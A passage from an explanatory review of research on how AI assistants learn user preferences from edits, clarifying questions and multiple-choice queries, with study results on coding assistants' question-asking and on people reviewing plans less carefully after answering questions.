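These results show that observation can work with a huge number of possible goals, but the conditions were favourable. The partner had a complete blueprint, and a misplaced block takes one action to remove. Someone planning a dinner may not know what they want yet, and can't easily take back an invitation. The study also didn't test an assistant that asked questions. Asking the partner to compare single steps would have been awkward, because more than half of the assistant's actions were movements, and it is hard to say whether it should have moved left or up.

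### What an edit shows

A partner who corrects a draft gives the assistant the same kind of evidence as one who breaks a misplaced block. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show that an assistant can interpret one edit in three ways. Such an edit might turn a formal invitation into a short, chatty one.

- The new text is an example to imitate, as in a demonstration.
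- The partner presumably prefers the new text to the draft, as in a pairwise comparison.
- The number of changes is a score for the draft, and a lower number is better.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two on summaries and emails. Another language model played the user and edited drafts to fit hidden preferences, such as brevity or bullet points. A thorough user applied all the preferences in every edit, while a casual one applied only some. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to change after training, measured as word changes divided by the length of the draft.

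| What the assistant learned from | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, casual edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, casual edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited texts as examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edited texts as preferred to drafts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating casual edits hardly improved the summaries, because a half-corrected draft is a poor example. Learning from comparisons requires only that the edited text be better than the draft, but when the edits were thorough, this method alone made the summaries worse than no training. Neither method is therefore reliable by itself. Using both was much better for summaries but not for emails.

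The assistant learned from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, far more than one person would produce while planning a dinner. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses a quicker method, in which a language model describes each edit in a short note. A note might record that the user changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" when first writing to Jack. For emails, the system ignores changes to content, such as dates, and keeps only changes to format and style. The note still doesn't include the user's reason for the change, and the user may want to be informal only with Jack.

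Drafts that the partner leaves alone are even harder to interpret, because editing takes effort. Suppose the assistant thinks its partner is equally likely to want a formal or an informal sign-off, and has written a formal one. Either kind of partner values their preferred sign-off 2 points more than the other, and β is 1. The table shows how sure the assistant should be of its partner's preference after each response.

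| Effort of editing (points) | If left alone: wants formal | If changed: wants informal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 78% | 94% |
| 3 | 58% | 98% |

The changes a busy partner bothers to make are therefore strong evidence of what they want, but a lack of changes is only weak evidence. Misra and colleagues' score gives an unchanged draft the best possible mark, whatever the partner's reason for not changing it.

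The assistant's draft can also influence the user's edit. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), an assistant explained hot dogs in a question-and-answer format. A simulated user rewrote the text for young children but kept the format. An assistant that learned from this edit could conclude that the user liked the format, although it came from the assistant's own wrong guess. Texts that the partner wrote without the assistant avoid this problem.

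The same paper shows that counting changes can be misleading. In its example, turning one haiku about hot dogs into another takes 17 changes, but turning the first into a plain sentence takes only 16. By this measure, a partner who wanted the other haiku would seem less satisfied than one who didn't want a poem.

### Questions in words

Assistants can choose questions by information gain, as robots do. An early version appears in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, by Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023). Their assistant has to find out which of ten products a shopper wants by asking yes-or-no questions:

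1. A language model suggests eight questions.
2. For each question, it judges which answers would fit each product.
3. The assistant asks the question with the highest information gain.
4. It rules out the products that don't fit the answer and starts again.

GPT-4 played the shopper in 150 shopping tasks. The assistant did better after three questions than the same language model did after four questions it chose itself. Three yes-or-no answers can sort ten products into at most eight groups, so even with perfect questions the assistant would find the right product only 80% of the time.

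This method assumes that the shopper never makes a mistake. One wrong answer rules out the right product for good.

Whether people answer correctly depends partly on the kind of question. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares multiple-choice questions with requests for examples. Suppose someone wants a program that blurs every face in their photos except Alice's, and supplies one edited photo. If Alice is the only blonde person in it, a program that leaves all blonde people unblurred would produce the same result on that photo. Earlier tools ask the user to mark up another photo, which is a form of demonstration. Barnaby and colleagues' tool, Socrates, looks for a situation in which the possible programs behave differently, describes it in words, and gives the user up to four outcomes to choose from.

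Eighteen computer science students tried both methods after the researchers had told them what each program should do.

| Task | Correct when choosing | Correct when giving examples | Seconds to choose | Seconds to give an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Restructuring data files | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Editing photos | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
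| Searching photos | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |

Overall, people were right 88.5% of the time when choosing and 64.1% of the time when giving examples, a significant difference. The difference in time was significant only for tables, where giving an example meant typing a whole table. With photos, people often overlooked or misidentified something. Demonstrations can therefore be unreliable even when people don't have to control a robot arm.

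Socrates discards every program that conflicts with an answer, so the risk of losing the right program grows with each question. If answers are independent and each is right 88.5% of the time, five answers will all be right only 54% of the time. An assistant that kept a belief over the programs, as the robots in earlier sections do over weights, could recover from a mistake.

An assistant could also ask the partner what matters to them, but people don't always know. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, effort to write, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine. Afterwards, people ranked these four factors. On average they put urgency first, just ahead of effort, but their choices depended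 on effort and showed no overall relationship with urgency.

The practical difference was small. A rule based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, a rule that weighted all four factors equally predicted 58.9%, and a rule based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3%. This is some reason to offer concrete versions instead of asking for general principles, though none of the rules predicted the choices well.

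### Do coding assistants ask when they should?

Preference queries are already common in software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 completed turns of work by Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. When the assistant stopped on its own, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

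*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) nevertheless describes Claude Code's clarifying questions as sporadic. The two accounts are compatible because the percentages measure why the assistant stopped, not how many tasks included a question. Anthropic also warns that some questions may be unnecessary or poorly timed.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures whether answers to their questions help coding assistants. The researchers removed details from the descriptions of 500 real software problems. Assistants tried to solve the problems from the full description, from the shortened one, and from the shortened one with a simulated user who knew the missing details. Every model solved significantly more problems when it had to ask the user questions than when it worked from the shortened description alone. With the user's answers, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89%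 as many problems as it did with the full description, and Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many.

By default, the models almost never asked questions. Even when told that questions were critical to success, Qwen 3 Coder asked none, while Llama asked about nearly every problem, whether or not it was complete. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, asking about 82% of the incomplete problems and 3% of the complete ones. It also needed only roughly four questions per problem to get about as much information as Qwen got from six when forced to ask. Claude first explored the code and then asked only about what it couldn't find there. Observing first and then asking questions therefore works well for a coding assistant.

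These models are now old, but *CONTRA* (2026) reports a similar problem and tests its remedy on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method generates several programs and asks about any differences in how they behave, which produces many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* also looks for questions that would change the program's behaviour, but filters out the unnecessary ones. With all four models tested, it scored highest on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary questions. The filter has much the same purpose as the ask-or-act calculation for robots, which gives no value to an answer that wouldn't change what the robot does.

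A robot can sometimes avoid a question by waiting, but waiting seems to work badly for code. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), two models built software from a client's incomplete requirements. They either asked all their questions before coding or could keep asking as they worked. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked beforehand and on seven only when it could keep asking. For the other, the figures were 29 and three. Models that could keep asking could also have asked everything first, so they must have used this freedom badly. The paper suggests that they need to get better at updating their plans and existing code when a late answer changes an assumption.

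### People check less after answering questions

In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), users compared questions from a coding assistant trained to ask for clarification with those from a baseline, and preferred the trained assistant's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases. But good questions can also make people less careful with what comes next.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people and everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each plan, and the other half saw the plan straight away. Everyone saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone might need a lock installed within a week and say they would rather install it themselves. The plan would match that preference but include a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

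| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All three differences were significant. People who answered questions were also more satisfied and felt better understood, though their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because their plans fitted their preferences, while the other group's plans were based on randomly chosen preferences. But a better fit doesn't justify accepting a plan in which a lock arrives a week late, because that lock is useless to both groups.

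Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a plan when the error was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% did when it was elsewhere. Again, the fit may explain some of this, since the assistant had to guess their preference for the part it hadn't asked about. But they also pointed out the error less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%), which is harder to explain by fit. A partner who has just told a robot how to carry the cups might pay less attention to which shelf it puts them on.
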